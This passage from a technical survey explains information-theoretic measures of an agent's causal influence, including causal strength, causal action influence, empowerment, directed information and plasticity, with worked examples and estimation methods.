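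Janzing and colleagues, who take this example from Ay and Polani, admit that it is somewhat unfair. The recordings would look the same if each variable simply followed its own past and ignored the other, so no amount of watching could reveal the influence. They therefore add noise. If each copy goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$T_{X \to Y} = h\big(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big) - h(\varepsilon), \qquad \mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = 1 - h(\varepsilon)$$

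With errors in 10% of copies, transfer entropy is 0.21 bits and causal strength is 0.53 bits. With errors in 1%, transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits while causal strength rises to 0.92 bits. Transfer entropy shrinks as $Y$ copies $X$ more reliably, although the noise now makes the influence detectable from recordings.

### A robot that leaves the lamp as it found it

Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and a robot always presses the button for the state the lamp is already in, so $A = S$. The button sets the lamp's next state, so $S' = A$. The old state determines which button the robot presses, so the conditional mutual information $I(S'; A \mid S)$ is zero. But if we cut the wire from the button and fed the lamp random presses instead, the state the robot chose would occur with probability ½ rather than 1, so the causal strength is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

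Janzing and colleagues prove that the two quantities are related by

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = I(X; Y \mid Z) + D\big(P_{Y \mid Z} \,\|\, P^{\text{cut}}_{Y \mid Z}\big)$$

where the last term is averaged over $Z$. This correction vanishes when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. For the copying robot it supplies the whole bit. If the robot presses the wrong button 10% of the time, conditional mutual information rises to 0.47 bits and the correction falls to 0.53, so the total remains 1 bit.

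To calculate the strength, we need to know what would happen if the robot pressed "on" while the lamp was off, which it never does. In an example adapted from Ay and Polani, the lamp could have either of two panels. With the first, the lamp always goes to the state the button selects. With the second, it does so only if that state matches its old one, and otherwise ends up on or off at random. The copying robot would produce identical records with both panels, but under random presses the button carries 1 bit with the first panel and 0.31 bits with the second.

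### A hidden common cause

In the last case, a hidden coin toss decides at each step which button the robot presses and, a moment later, whether the lamp is on. The panel isn't connected to anything. Mutual information and transfer entropy are both 1 bit. Information flow and causal information gain are zero, because setting the button from outside doesn't affect the lamp.

Causal strength is also zero, since there is no arrow from the button to the lamp. But Janzing and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects more than one of the observed ones. Someone who doesn't know about the coin might draw an arrow from button to lamp, calculate its strength from the records and get 1 bit. Calculating the interventional measures correctly requires either the right graph or a real experiment.

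Simoes and colleagues give a less extreme example, about an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the weather and on advertising. The number of people wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has 0.41. Choosing how to influence sales by mutual information would therefore favor shorts, which are related to sales only because warm weather brings out both shorts and customers. The causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

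The table gives the values in bits for the four cases. The row for causal action influence assumes that the lamp's responses come from a real experiment.

| Measure | Toggle button | Mutual copying | Copying robot | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Information flow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information flow, old state set | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
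| Causal strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal information gain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal action influence, averaged over states | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Five criteria for a good measure

Janzing and colleagues propose five criteria, though they don't insist that every reasonable measure must meet them:

- **Markov condition:** if a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still be consistent with the joint distribution.
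- **Mutual information:** if the whole graph is $X \to Y$, the strength is $I(X;Y)$.
- **Locality:** the strength of $X \to Y$ depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- **Lower bound:** the strength of $X \to Y$ is at least the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given the other direct causes of $Y$.
- **Heredity:** if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset.

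The toggle button rules out several measures. Mutual information and plain information flow are zero there, but no graph without the arrow from button to lamp fits the joint distribution, so they fail the Markov condition. They also fail the lower bound, which is 1 bit. Causal information gain and the average causal effect, a common measure in statistics (the change in the probability that $Y = 1$ when we switch $X$ from 0 to 1), are also zero, so they fail both criteria too.

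Transfer entropy fails on the variables that copy each other. Locality lets us ignore everything except $X \to Y$, and the mutual information criterion then requires the strength of that arrow to be 1 bit. Conditional mutual information fails in the same way on the copying robot. Directed information has the same problem as transfer entropy because it also conditions on the target's past.

Information flow with $Z$ set from outside fails locality, because it depends on whether $Z$ causes $X$ or $X$ causes $Z$. When the robot copies the lamp, setting the lamp's old state also fixes the press, so the flow is zero. If the press instead caused the lamp's old state, the press would stay random and the flow would be 1 bit, even though the joint distribution would be the same.

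Janzing and colleagues feed the loose ends of cut wires independently to preserve heredity. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are always equal and $Y = X \text{ xor } Z$, so $Y$ is always 0. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer cuts both wires but feeds the loose ends matching values. $Y$ then stays at 0, so the pair of arrows has zero strength even though each arrow has 1 bit on its own, which violates heredity. Feeding the loose ends independently gives the pair 1 bit.

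Their own measure meets all five criteria but still has surprising properties. If three relays each carry a copy of the same bit and a receiver takes a majority vote, cutting any one relay doesn't change the result. Each arrow into the receiver therefore has zero strength, though the three together have a strength of 1 bit. If one switch controls ten lamps, the arrows from the switch to the lamps have a combined strength of 10 bits, though the switch's position contains only 1 bit. A large number of bits can therefore mean that one simple choice affects many things.

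Janzing and colleagues' criteria don't single out one measure either. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that Ay and Polani's flow has no chain rule, which would let us split information from several sources into a sum of separate terms. The paper defines a different flow, calculated without interventions, that has a chain rule and also satisfies the criteria.

### Causal strength as an average over states

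Causal strength and causal action influence agree on all four cases, and Seitzer and colleagues show why. Take the arrow from the action $A$ to entity $j$'s next state $S'_j$, with the current state $S$ as the other direct cause. Its causal strength is

$$\mathfrak{C}_{A \to S'_j} = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, D\Big(P_{S'_j \mid s,a} \,\Big\|\, \sum_{a'} p(a')\, P_{S'_j \mid s,a'}\Big)$$

where $p(a')$ is how often the agent takes action $a'$ overall. If the policy ignores the state, then $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $p(a)$ are the same distribution, $\pi(a)$. The mixture on the right becomes $P_{S'_j \mid s}$, the ordinary distribution of outcomes in state $s$, and the inner sum becomes causal action influence. Therefore

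$$\mathfrak{C}_{A \to S'_j} = \sum_s p(s)\, C^j(s)$$

If the policy depends on the state, the mixture no longer matches the actual outcomes, because it weights actions by how often the agent takes them overall rather than in that particular state. Seitzer and colleagues count this as another reason to use uniformly random actions, which don't depend on the state.

### Choosing a distribution over actions

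Even when actions don't depend on the state, we have to decide how often each action occurs. Janzing and colleagues use the actual frequencies, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data.

The case against using an agent's own habits is clearest in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019). The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a game in which one network sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The networks take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both score if it is the better tool for the fruit. Networks can do well at such games without really communicating, so the researchers wanted to know whether the symbols affected what the other player did.

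In one example, a speaker almost always says "u" and very rarely "v", and a listener repeats whatever it hears. The speaker controls the listener completely, but if the speaker says "v" 1% of the time, the mutual information between them is only $h(0.01) = 0.08$ bits, where $h$ is the binary entropy. A small sample might contain no "v" at all, giving an estimate of zero. Enumerating every possible message removes the sampling error, but the mutual information is still small because each message is weighted by how often the speaker uses it. If we instead draw messages uniformly, the listener hears "v" half the time and the mutual information is 1 bit.

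Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore measure the divergence between the listener's response to the actual message and its average response to uniformly drawn ones. They count a game as two-way communication if this divergence exceeds 0.1 at least once in each direction. Among players without memory, 88% of games passed this test when the messages got through, and 1.4% when the researchers blocked them. The players chose the better tool in 97% of games with communication and 85% without.

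But a uniform distribution depends on how we list the actions, as in the example of the robot with many ways of waving. If the speaker had 99 symbols that the listener treats as "u" and one that it treats as "v", drawing symbols uniformly would again give only 0.08 bits. Each version of "u" would have an effect of about 0.01, which is below Bouchacourt and Baroni's threshold, so nearly everything the speaker says would be classified as having no influence.

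Simoes and colleagues leave the choice of protocol to the user. With a uniform protocol, their gain matches what the philosopher Paul Griffiths and colleagues call the "specificity" of a cause, and other work in philosophy argues that different distributions capture different aspects of causation. A protocol can also describe a definite plan. In one of their 2024 examples, a radiologist wants to know how much a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, adds to what a scan reveals about a disease. The protocol gives the contrast agent to every patient, because the radiologist is considering doing so. A designer who wants to know what a robot could do has no such plan, so has to choose the distribution some other way.

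## Empowerment: the most influence an agent could have

One option is to try every distribution over actions and keep the one that gives the most bits. The result is a channel capacity, which depends on what the actions do but not on how often the agent takes them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv named this quantity empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a goal that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings, because feedback from evolution is rare and often comes in the form of death. Their rule of thumb was that, everything else being equal, you should keep your options open. For example, players of the board game Othello do better when they have more moves available, and money or high status lets people do more things.

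### From actions to a later sensor reading

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes $n$ actions, $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and $O_n$ is what its sensors read just after the last one. Its $n$-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \ldots, a_n)} I(A_1, \ldots, A_n; O_n \mid S = s)$$

The maximum is over distributions on whole action sequences, so the actions in a sequence can depend on each other. The agent picks its sequence as if by intervention, so hidden causes of its usual behaviour don't affect the result.

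Klyubin and colleagues' original formula leaves out the state and uses outcome probabilities averaged over everything the agent doesn't know. Salge and colleagues' survey, *Empowerment*, gives both versions and explains that this averaging can lower empowerment but never raise it. With the toggle button, for example, an agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if it knows whether the lamp is on, and 0 bits if it has no idea.

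### Influence the agent can perceive

In their other paper of 2005, also called *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain why the channel ends at the agent's own sensors. They ask whether turning a page with your left hand is different from turning it with your right. The result is the same if only the visible page matters, but not if the feeling of the moving hand matters too. The answer therefore depends on which differences count, and they count the ones that the agent can perceive. They accept that this excludes some real effects. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any result of this, even indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

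Empowerment therefore depends on how well an agent's senses match its abilities. In a place with no light, eyes add nothing to an agent's empowerment, because its actions can't change what it sees. If the agent can produce a flash, the eyes and the flash together add to its empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful.

This is a drawback for a household robot. If none of its sensors can detect the vase, breaking it does not count as influence, even though the owner will notice. A designer who cares about the vase has to include it in what the robot senses.

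### Counting outcomes in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sensor reading. Once we know the sequence, no uncertainty remains, so $H(O_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_n) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(O_n)$. This entropy is largest when all the readings within reach are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing among those sequences at random. If there are $R$ distinguishable readings within reach, then

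$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 R$$

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and it senses its own position. Within $n$ steps it can reach $1 + 4 + 8 + \ldots + 4n = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells, which gives 5 cells (2.32 bits) in one step, 13 (3.70 bits) in two and 61 (5.93 bits) in five. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but most end in the same cell as another sequence.

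The researchers then put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment in the cells around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense where the box was.

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
| Agent doesn't sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box lowers the empowerment of an agent right beside it. The agent can't enter the box's cell or get around the box in time to reach the two furthest cells behind it, which leaves 58 cells, or 5.86 bits. A pushable box raises empowerment because the agent can choose among combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent can't sense the box, a pushable box doesn't change its empowerment.

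The definition also allows using the whole series of readings instead of only the last one. On the empty grid, an observer who saw the agent's position after every step could work out all five actions, so five-step empowerment would be $\log_2 3125 = 11.6$ bits, nearly twice as much. The extra bits come from distinguishing different routes to the same cell.

Counting outcomes also gives each one the same weight. An agent that can walk to any of 61 identical patches of floor has 5.93 bits of empowerment, while a doctor whose only choice is to save a patient or let them die has 1 bit.

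### Comparison with causal action influence

The robot beside the vase can leave it standing or break it, so its one-step empowerment over the vase is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, compared with a causal action influence of 0.47. The robot would reach 1 bit by knocking the vase over half the time, which puts both "standing" and "broken" 1 bit away from the average outcome. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes this average as the centre of the set of distributions that the agent can bring about, and empowerment as the set's radius. Uniformly random actions put the average off-centre, 0.15 bits from "standing" and 3.32 bits from "broken".

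Adding more ways of waving doesn't change this maximum, and the action probabilities that achieve it can leave out actions with unreliable results. On a panel with the buttons "on", "off" and "random", an agent that presses each button equally often conveys 0.67 bits about the lamp, but it can convey 1 bit by never pressing "random" and pressing the other two equally often.

The uniform distribution is one of those that the maximum ranges over, so for the same entity and a single step,

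$$C^j(s) \le \max_{p(a)} I(S'_j; A \mid S = s)$$

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the same bound for any policy. Causal action influence equals empowerment when uniform actions happen to be the best choice, as with the two-button lamp, where both are 0.53 bits. If either is zero, so is the other, because Seitzer and colleagues proved that dependence under any policy implies dependence under the uniform one. But they can differ greatly. If one action in a million breaks the vase, causal action influence is almost zero and empowerment is still 1 bit. Empowerment describes an agent that knows what each action does, whereas an agent still acting at random would almost never choose the one that breaks the vase.

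Empowerment can also be measured over several steps. The robot that can push a trolley into the vase has no causal action influence over the vase when it decides whether to push, but it has 1 bit of empowerment over any period long enough for the trolley to arrive. Adding up one-step values doesn't always give the multi-step value. In Belikov's example, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the environment then shows whether the two choices differed. If the agent chooses at random, neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so the one-step values add up to zero. The two choices together determine the result, so the value over both steps is 1 bit.

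The researcher must also choose the number of steps. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. With enough steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere. Every cell would score $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, and the measure would no longer distinguish good positions from bad ones.

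Causal action influence measures influence over one chosen entity, while empowerment usually covers everything the agent senses. Suppose the robot senses its own arm as well as the vase, and its ten actions leave the arm in ten different positions. Its empowerment is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits whether it is beside the vase or across the room, so we can't tell from it whether the vase is within reach. Causal action influence over the vase drops from 0.47 bits beside the vase to zero across the room. Empowerment also drops to zero across the room if we restrict the sensor to the vase. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that picks out the parts of the state the agent wants to control.

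### Effective empowerment

Neither measure takes account of the robot's habits, so a careful robot and a clumsy one get the same score. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, therefore distinguishes empowerment, the most information an agent could send, from effective empowerment, the information it actually sends under its current policy. Belikov calls the latter on-policy empowerment, and many papers call it simply empowerment. For the vase, effective empowerment ranges from 0 to 1 bit, depending on how often the robot knocks the vase over, and empowerment is the maximum, 1 bit.

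An agent that seeks high empowerment can behave differently from one that maximizes effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues imagine a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the robot seeks states with high empowerment, it climbs to the top and stays there, because it could go anywhere from the top. If it maximizes effective empowerment, it runs down the hill in many different directions, because where it ends up then depends on the direction it chose.

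Most skill-learning methods train the second behaviour. The agent receives a random label $z$ at the start and acts according to it. Training rewards the agent when its later states reveal which label it had, which increases $I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s)$, where $S_+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in continuous settings with many dimensions. Reports that a large neural network maximizes empowerment in such settings therefore usually refer to effective empowerment.

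*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can use potential empowerment. The agent can follow the policy that achieves the channel capacity in each state, or it can follow a policy that travels to states where the capacity is high. In a grid navigation task, agents pre-trained with either policy needed less data to learn the task than agents without pre-training, and those pre-trained to seek high-capacity states needed the least.

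Ji and colleagues also ask when empowerment is worth having. They prove that if there are finitely many states and the agent's future task is equally likely to favor any of them, high empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt once the task is known. With continuous states this guarantee fails, and a state can have unlimited empowerment but offer almost no benefit. For example, a robot that can place a pebble with microscopic precision anywhere within a one-millimetre range can produce a great many distinguishable outcomes. But if the reward changes only gradually with the pebble's position, the robot's choice hardly affects the reward.

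### Agents that react to what they see

In the original definition, the agent is open-loop, meaning it chooses all $n$ actions in advance and carries them out regardless of what happens. A closed-loop agent can change its later actions in response to what it observes along the way.

An agent can have more influence if it sees the result of one action before choosing the next. Suppose a lamp is off, and a button toggles it 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. A robot has two steps and can press or wait at each. An open-loop robot must choose both actions in advance. To end with the lamp on, it does best to press once, which works 90% of the time, because a second press would probably turn the lamp off again. A closed-loop robot can press, check the lamp and press again only if it is still off, which works 99% of the time. Either robot can keep the lamp off by waiting. If we treat the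 robot's plan as the message and the lamp's final state as the signal, the capacity is 0.76 bits for the open-loop robot and 0.96 bits for the closed-loop one.

Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most situations, while making the calculation much harder. Feedback also creates a problem of definition, because once actions respond to observations, information flows both ways between the actions and the environment, and ordinary mutual information counts both flows.

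Belikov gives an example of mutual information without influence. A dealer draws a random card at each step, shows it to a robot and adds it to a stack on the table. The robot waves its left hand if the card is red and its right hand if it is black. After ten cards, anyone who looks through the stack can work out all ten waves. The waves and the final stack therefore share 10 bits of mutual information, although the robot had no effect on the cards. An agent rewarded for this mutual information would learn to copy its surroundings.

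### Directed information

Capdepuy's solution is to use directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Here $A_{1:i}$ means the first $i$ actions. Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next observation when the earlier observations are already known. For the robot that waves at cards, every term is zero, because its waves only repeat cards that have already appeared, and those cards don't help to predict the next one.

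Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of directed information over all agents that can react to what they observe. For agents that ignore their observations, directed information equals ordinary mutual information. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that closed-loop empowerment is at least as large as the open-loop version, because the maximum includes agents that ignore their observations and because the full series of observations includes the final one. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) shows how to compute the directed information from actions to states one step at a time.

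Suppose Belikov's robot also has a notebook. If it writes down the colour of each card, the directed information from its actions to what it later sees is still zero, because each entry was predictable from the card. If it writes "red" or "black" at random, the directed information is one bit per step. The robot does control what the notebook contains, but that control is useless, and harmful if somebody needed a record of the cards. Belikov warns that rewards based on information can lead an agent to write at random like this.

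Belikov uses a different correction. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the actions beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. The corrected reward replaces the first term with the uncertainty about each action at the moment the robot takes it, which is zero if the robot is copying a card it has just seen. Copying then gets no reward. However, the corrected reward is not a mutual information and can be negative. If the dealer removes a card after showing it, so that nobody can later tell which way the robot waved, the reward for copying that card is −1 bit.

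### Windows of time and a conservation law

Massey's formula starts at the first step and covers the same number of actions and observations. This makes it awkward for asking, say, how much an agent's first ten actions affected what it saw an hour later. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend it to any window of actions, from step $a$ to step $b$, and any window of observations, from step $c$ to step $d$:

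$$I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(A_{a:\min(b,i)}; O_i \mid A_{1:a-1}, O_{1:i-1}\big)$$

This is generalized directed information. Each term includes only actions taken by step $i$, so later actions aren't counted as influencing earlier observations. Each term also holds fixed the actions before the window. Otherwise, a later action and a later observation would look connected if an early action determined both. Holding the past fixed doesn't account for unrecorded causes, but Abel and colleagues assume that the agent and its environment affect each other only through actions and observations.

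When both windows run from the first step to step $n$, we get Massey's formula again. Maximizing it over open-loop agents gives the version of Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment that counts all $n$ observations. Abel and colleagues equate this with the version that counts only the last observation, but on the empty grid the first is 11.6 bits and the second is 5.93 bits.

Their main result about the new quantity is a conservation law:

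$$I(A_{a:b}; O_{c:d} \mid A_{1:a-1}, O_{1:c-1}) = I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}) + I(O_{c:d} \hookrightarrow A_{a:b})$$

The hooked arrow means that each action can depend only on observations from earlier steps. So the information the two windows share, given what came before, is exactly the sum of the flow from actions to observations and the flow from observations to actions. Suppose Alice says a random "yes" or "no" and Bob repeats it, and then Bob says a random "yes" or "no" and Alice repeats it. What Alice says and what Bob says share 2 bits, 1 in each direction. In the card example, all 10 bits flow from the cards to the robot.

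### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues call the flow from observations to actions the agent's plasticity:

$$\mathfrak{P} = I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

This is the value for one agent in one environment. The potential version takes the maximum over a set of environments. Plasticity is positive exactly when, at some step, knowing the observations reduces our uncertainty about the agent's action. An agent that always does the same thing, or follows a sequence fixed in advance, has zero plasticity.

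An agent turns a history of observations and actions into a next action, and an environment turns such a history into a next observation. Mathematically they are the same kind of object, so we can swap their roles. The agent's plasticity is then the environment's effective empowerment over the agent, and the agent's effective empowerment is the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play is by definition Bob's plasticity towards Alice. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, so they have more ways to influence the other player.

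The word "plasticity" usually refers to the ability of brains or neural networks to learn, but this definition requires no learning. In Abel and colleagues' proof, the agent with the most plasticity follows a fixed rule of responding to each random observation with the matching action. The definition can also miss learning. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its actions determine everything it observes. A mouse exploring an unfamiliar maze with fixed walls therefore has zero plasticity, however much it learns. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, which would account for what the agent doesn't know.

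### A limit on the sum

Abel and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment and plasticity compete for limited room. Take one agent in one environment, a window of $k$ actions and a window of $l$ observations. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $|\mathcal{O}|$ possible observations, then

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le \min\{k \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,\; l \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|\}$$

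By the conservation law, the sum on the left is the information that the two windows share. This can't exceed the entropy of either window, and $k$ actions have at most $k \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits of entropy. (The printed theorem uses $b - a$ as the length of a window from step $a$ to step $b$, which is one step too few. For a single action and a single observation its limit would be zero, and a robot that controls a lamp would break it.)

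They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The lever fully controls the light in the far-right room and does nothing in the far-left room, where a coin toss decides. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time. Suppose it works half the time in the middle room, and a coin toss decides otherwise. The light then matches the mouse's choice 75% of the time. If the mouse chooses on and off equally often, its influence is $1 - h(0.25) = 0.19$ bits. The other 0.81 bits of the light's entropy are new information to the mouse, which it may or may not act on. The mouse gets no new information from the light in the far-right room and a full bit in the far-left room.

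Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximize both quantities at once, and suggest that designers should balance them. The theorem supports the first claim only for the same agent, environment and pair of windows, so an agent can be open to influence in one period and exert influence in another. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the sum of the two quantities. If an agent and its environment don't affect each other, both quantities are zero and could increase together. The trade-off becomes strict only when actions and observations already share as much information as their windows can hold.

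### Seeking plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, look for the policy that makes an agent as plastic as possible. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the reward for the next step plus the value of the situation that follows, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$. Theirs, for an agent that has just taken action $a$ in state $s$ and now finds itself in $s'$, is

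$$V(s, a) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi(a' \mid s, a, s')}{q(a' \mid s, a)} + \gamma V(s', a')\right]$$

where $q$ is the probability of the next action $a'$ before anyone knows $s'$. Averaged over what might happen, the logarithm is $I(S'; A' \mid S, A)$, the information that the new state provides about the agent's response to it. Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly applying the equation shrinks any error by the factor $\gamma$, so it has exactly one solution and the procedure converges to it.

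The proof is sound, but the solution doesn't quite maximize plasticity as Abel and colleagues define it. The reward covers only the agent's response to the latest state, given the previous state and action, so an agent isn't rewarded for acting on something it saw several steps ago. Lucas and Precup acknowledge the discrepancy. They found policies with equal value under their equation but different amounts of plasticity.

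In an environment with two states and two actions, their method converged on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. They also tested it on a grid with two rooms, one where the agent could control its movement and another where every action sent it to a random cell. The agent went to the random room, where it could respond to something new at every step but couldn't control where it went or learn anything from the noise.

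## Estimating influence from data

All the values so far come from examples with known probabilities. A real robot doesn't know how likely a push is to move a cup, so it has to estimate its influence from a record of what it did and what happened next.

The obvious way to estimate the probabilities in the formula is to count outcomes. If the robot pressed "on" ten times and the lamp came on nine times, we use 0.9 as the probability that the lamp comes on after that press. With little data, however, this method can indicate influence where there is none. Suppose a child is switching the lamp at random, and the robot tries each of its two buttons once. Half the time, the lamp's state will differ between the two presses, giving an estimate of 1 bit of influence. The average estimate is half a bit, although the correct value is zero.

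More presses would fix this for a lamp, but a cup is almost never in exactly the same position twice. Seitzer and colleagues point out that each continuous state appears in the data only once, so there are no repeated observations to count. They add that older estimators, which compare each data point with its nearest neighbours, work badly when the state has many dimensions.

Empowerment is even harder to estimate because it covers sequences of actions. The grid agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions and nearly ten million sequences of ten. The number of states can be even larger. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values.

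### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

For a small channel with known probabilities, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly adjusting the distribution over actions. It starts with some distribution $\omega(a)$, usually uniform. Each round calculates the divergence $D(a)$ between the outcome of action $a$ and the average outcome, and then gives more weight to actions whose outcomes stand out:

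$$\omega_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{\omega(a)\, 2^{D(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a} \omega(a)\, 2^{D(a)}$$

For the vase with ten actions, the first round looks like this:

| Action | $\omega(a)$ | $D(a)$ in bits | $\omega(a)\,2^{D(a)}$ | New $\omega(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each of nine harmless actions | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.056 |

The numbers in the fourth column add up to $Z = 2$ over all ten actions, and dividing by 2 gives the new distribution. This distribution already achieves the capacity of 1 bit, so a second round would not change it.

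Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that one round from a uniform start is always enough in a deterministic world. The round divides each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that lead to the same place, which makes all reachable places equally likely. Noisy actions need more rounds. On the panel with the buttons "on", "off" and "random", the information starts at 0.67 bits and rises to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 over three rounds as the weight on "random" shrinks.

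*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the capacity can be calculated for each state separately, without results from neighboring states. But Mohamed and Rezende estimate that the full calculation takes about $N^n S^2$ operations for $N$ actions, $n$ steps and $S$ states. A maze with 400 cells, five actions and five steps needs about 500 million. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. If these are estimated from a few trials, the capacity tends to be too high, because the algorithm favors actions whose results happened to look unusual.

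### A learned model and sampled actions

Seitzer and colleagues replace counting with a neural network, which can generalize from similar states. Given a state $s$ and an action $a$, the network predicts a bell curve for the entity's next state, with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and variance $\sigma^2(s,a)$. For a single coordinate, training minimizes the average over recorded transitions of

$$\frac{\big(s'_j - \mu(s,a)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(s,a)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(s,a)$$

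The first term penalizes errors, but less so where the predicted variance is high. The second term keeps the network from predicting a high variance everywhere.

To estimate causal action influence in state $s$, they draw $K$ actions uniformly at random and get a bell curve for each. The average of these curves, called a mixture, stands in for the outcome when the action is unknown. The estimate is the average divergence of the individual curves from the mixture:

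$$\hat{C}^j(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D\Big(p(s'_j \mid s, a_i) \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(s'_j \mid s, a_k)\Big)$$

This estimate can't exceed $\log_2 K$. The mixture contains each action's curve with weight $1/K$, so it is everywhere at least $1/K$ times as high as that curve, and the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than $K$. Seitzer and colleagues used 64 actions when they tested how well the estimate detects influence, which limits it to 6 bits, and 32 when training robots, which limits it to 5. The limit hardly matters for deciding whether an arm can move a cup at all, but it would matter for comparing two very precise robots, which could both score 6 bits.

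*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with the correct transition probabilities, this kind of estimate is on average no higher than the true mutual information, and that the bound tightens as $K$ grows. If we instead leave each action's own curve out of its mixture, we get an upper bound, so the two versions bracket the true value. Neither bound is guaranteed if the network's predictions are wrong.

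A sample can also miss rare actions. If one action in a hundred knocks over the vase, a sample of 64 random actions has a 53% chance of including no such action, in which case the estimate is zero instead of 0.08 bits.

Estimates can also be wrong because the divergence between a bell curve and a mixture of bell curves has no exact formula. Seitzer and colleagues average two approximations and replace negative results with zero. When every action has the same effect, the true divergence is zero, but their average is about −0.11 bits per coordinate. For an object with three coordinates, the error is about −0.33 bits, so a real influence of 0.1 bits can come out as zero.

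The quality of the estimate depends most on the network. Ideally it would train on random actions, but a robot that acts at random rarely touches anything. Seitzer and colleagues got better models by training on all the robot's experience, even though this can bias the models. They also found that networks sometimes fail to learn that the action affects the object. Yuan and colleagues made this easier to learn by having the network only correct a simple model of how the robot and the box move.

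Some researchers train a second model that predicts the next state without the action, instead of averaging over sampled actions. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) learns both models from recorded transitions. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (Han, Basu and colleagues, 2024) similarly compares predictions made from all the inputs with predictions made with one input left out, and draws a causal arrow if the difference exceeds a threshold. This method also works when part of the state is hidden, because it infers the hidden part from earlier and later observations. But a model trained without the action averages over the actions in the data, so a robot that always did the same thing in some state will seem to have no influence there.

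### Testing whether the estimate detects influence

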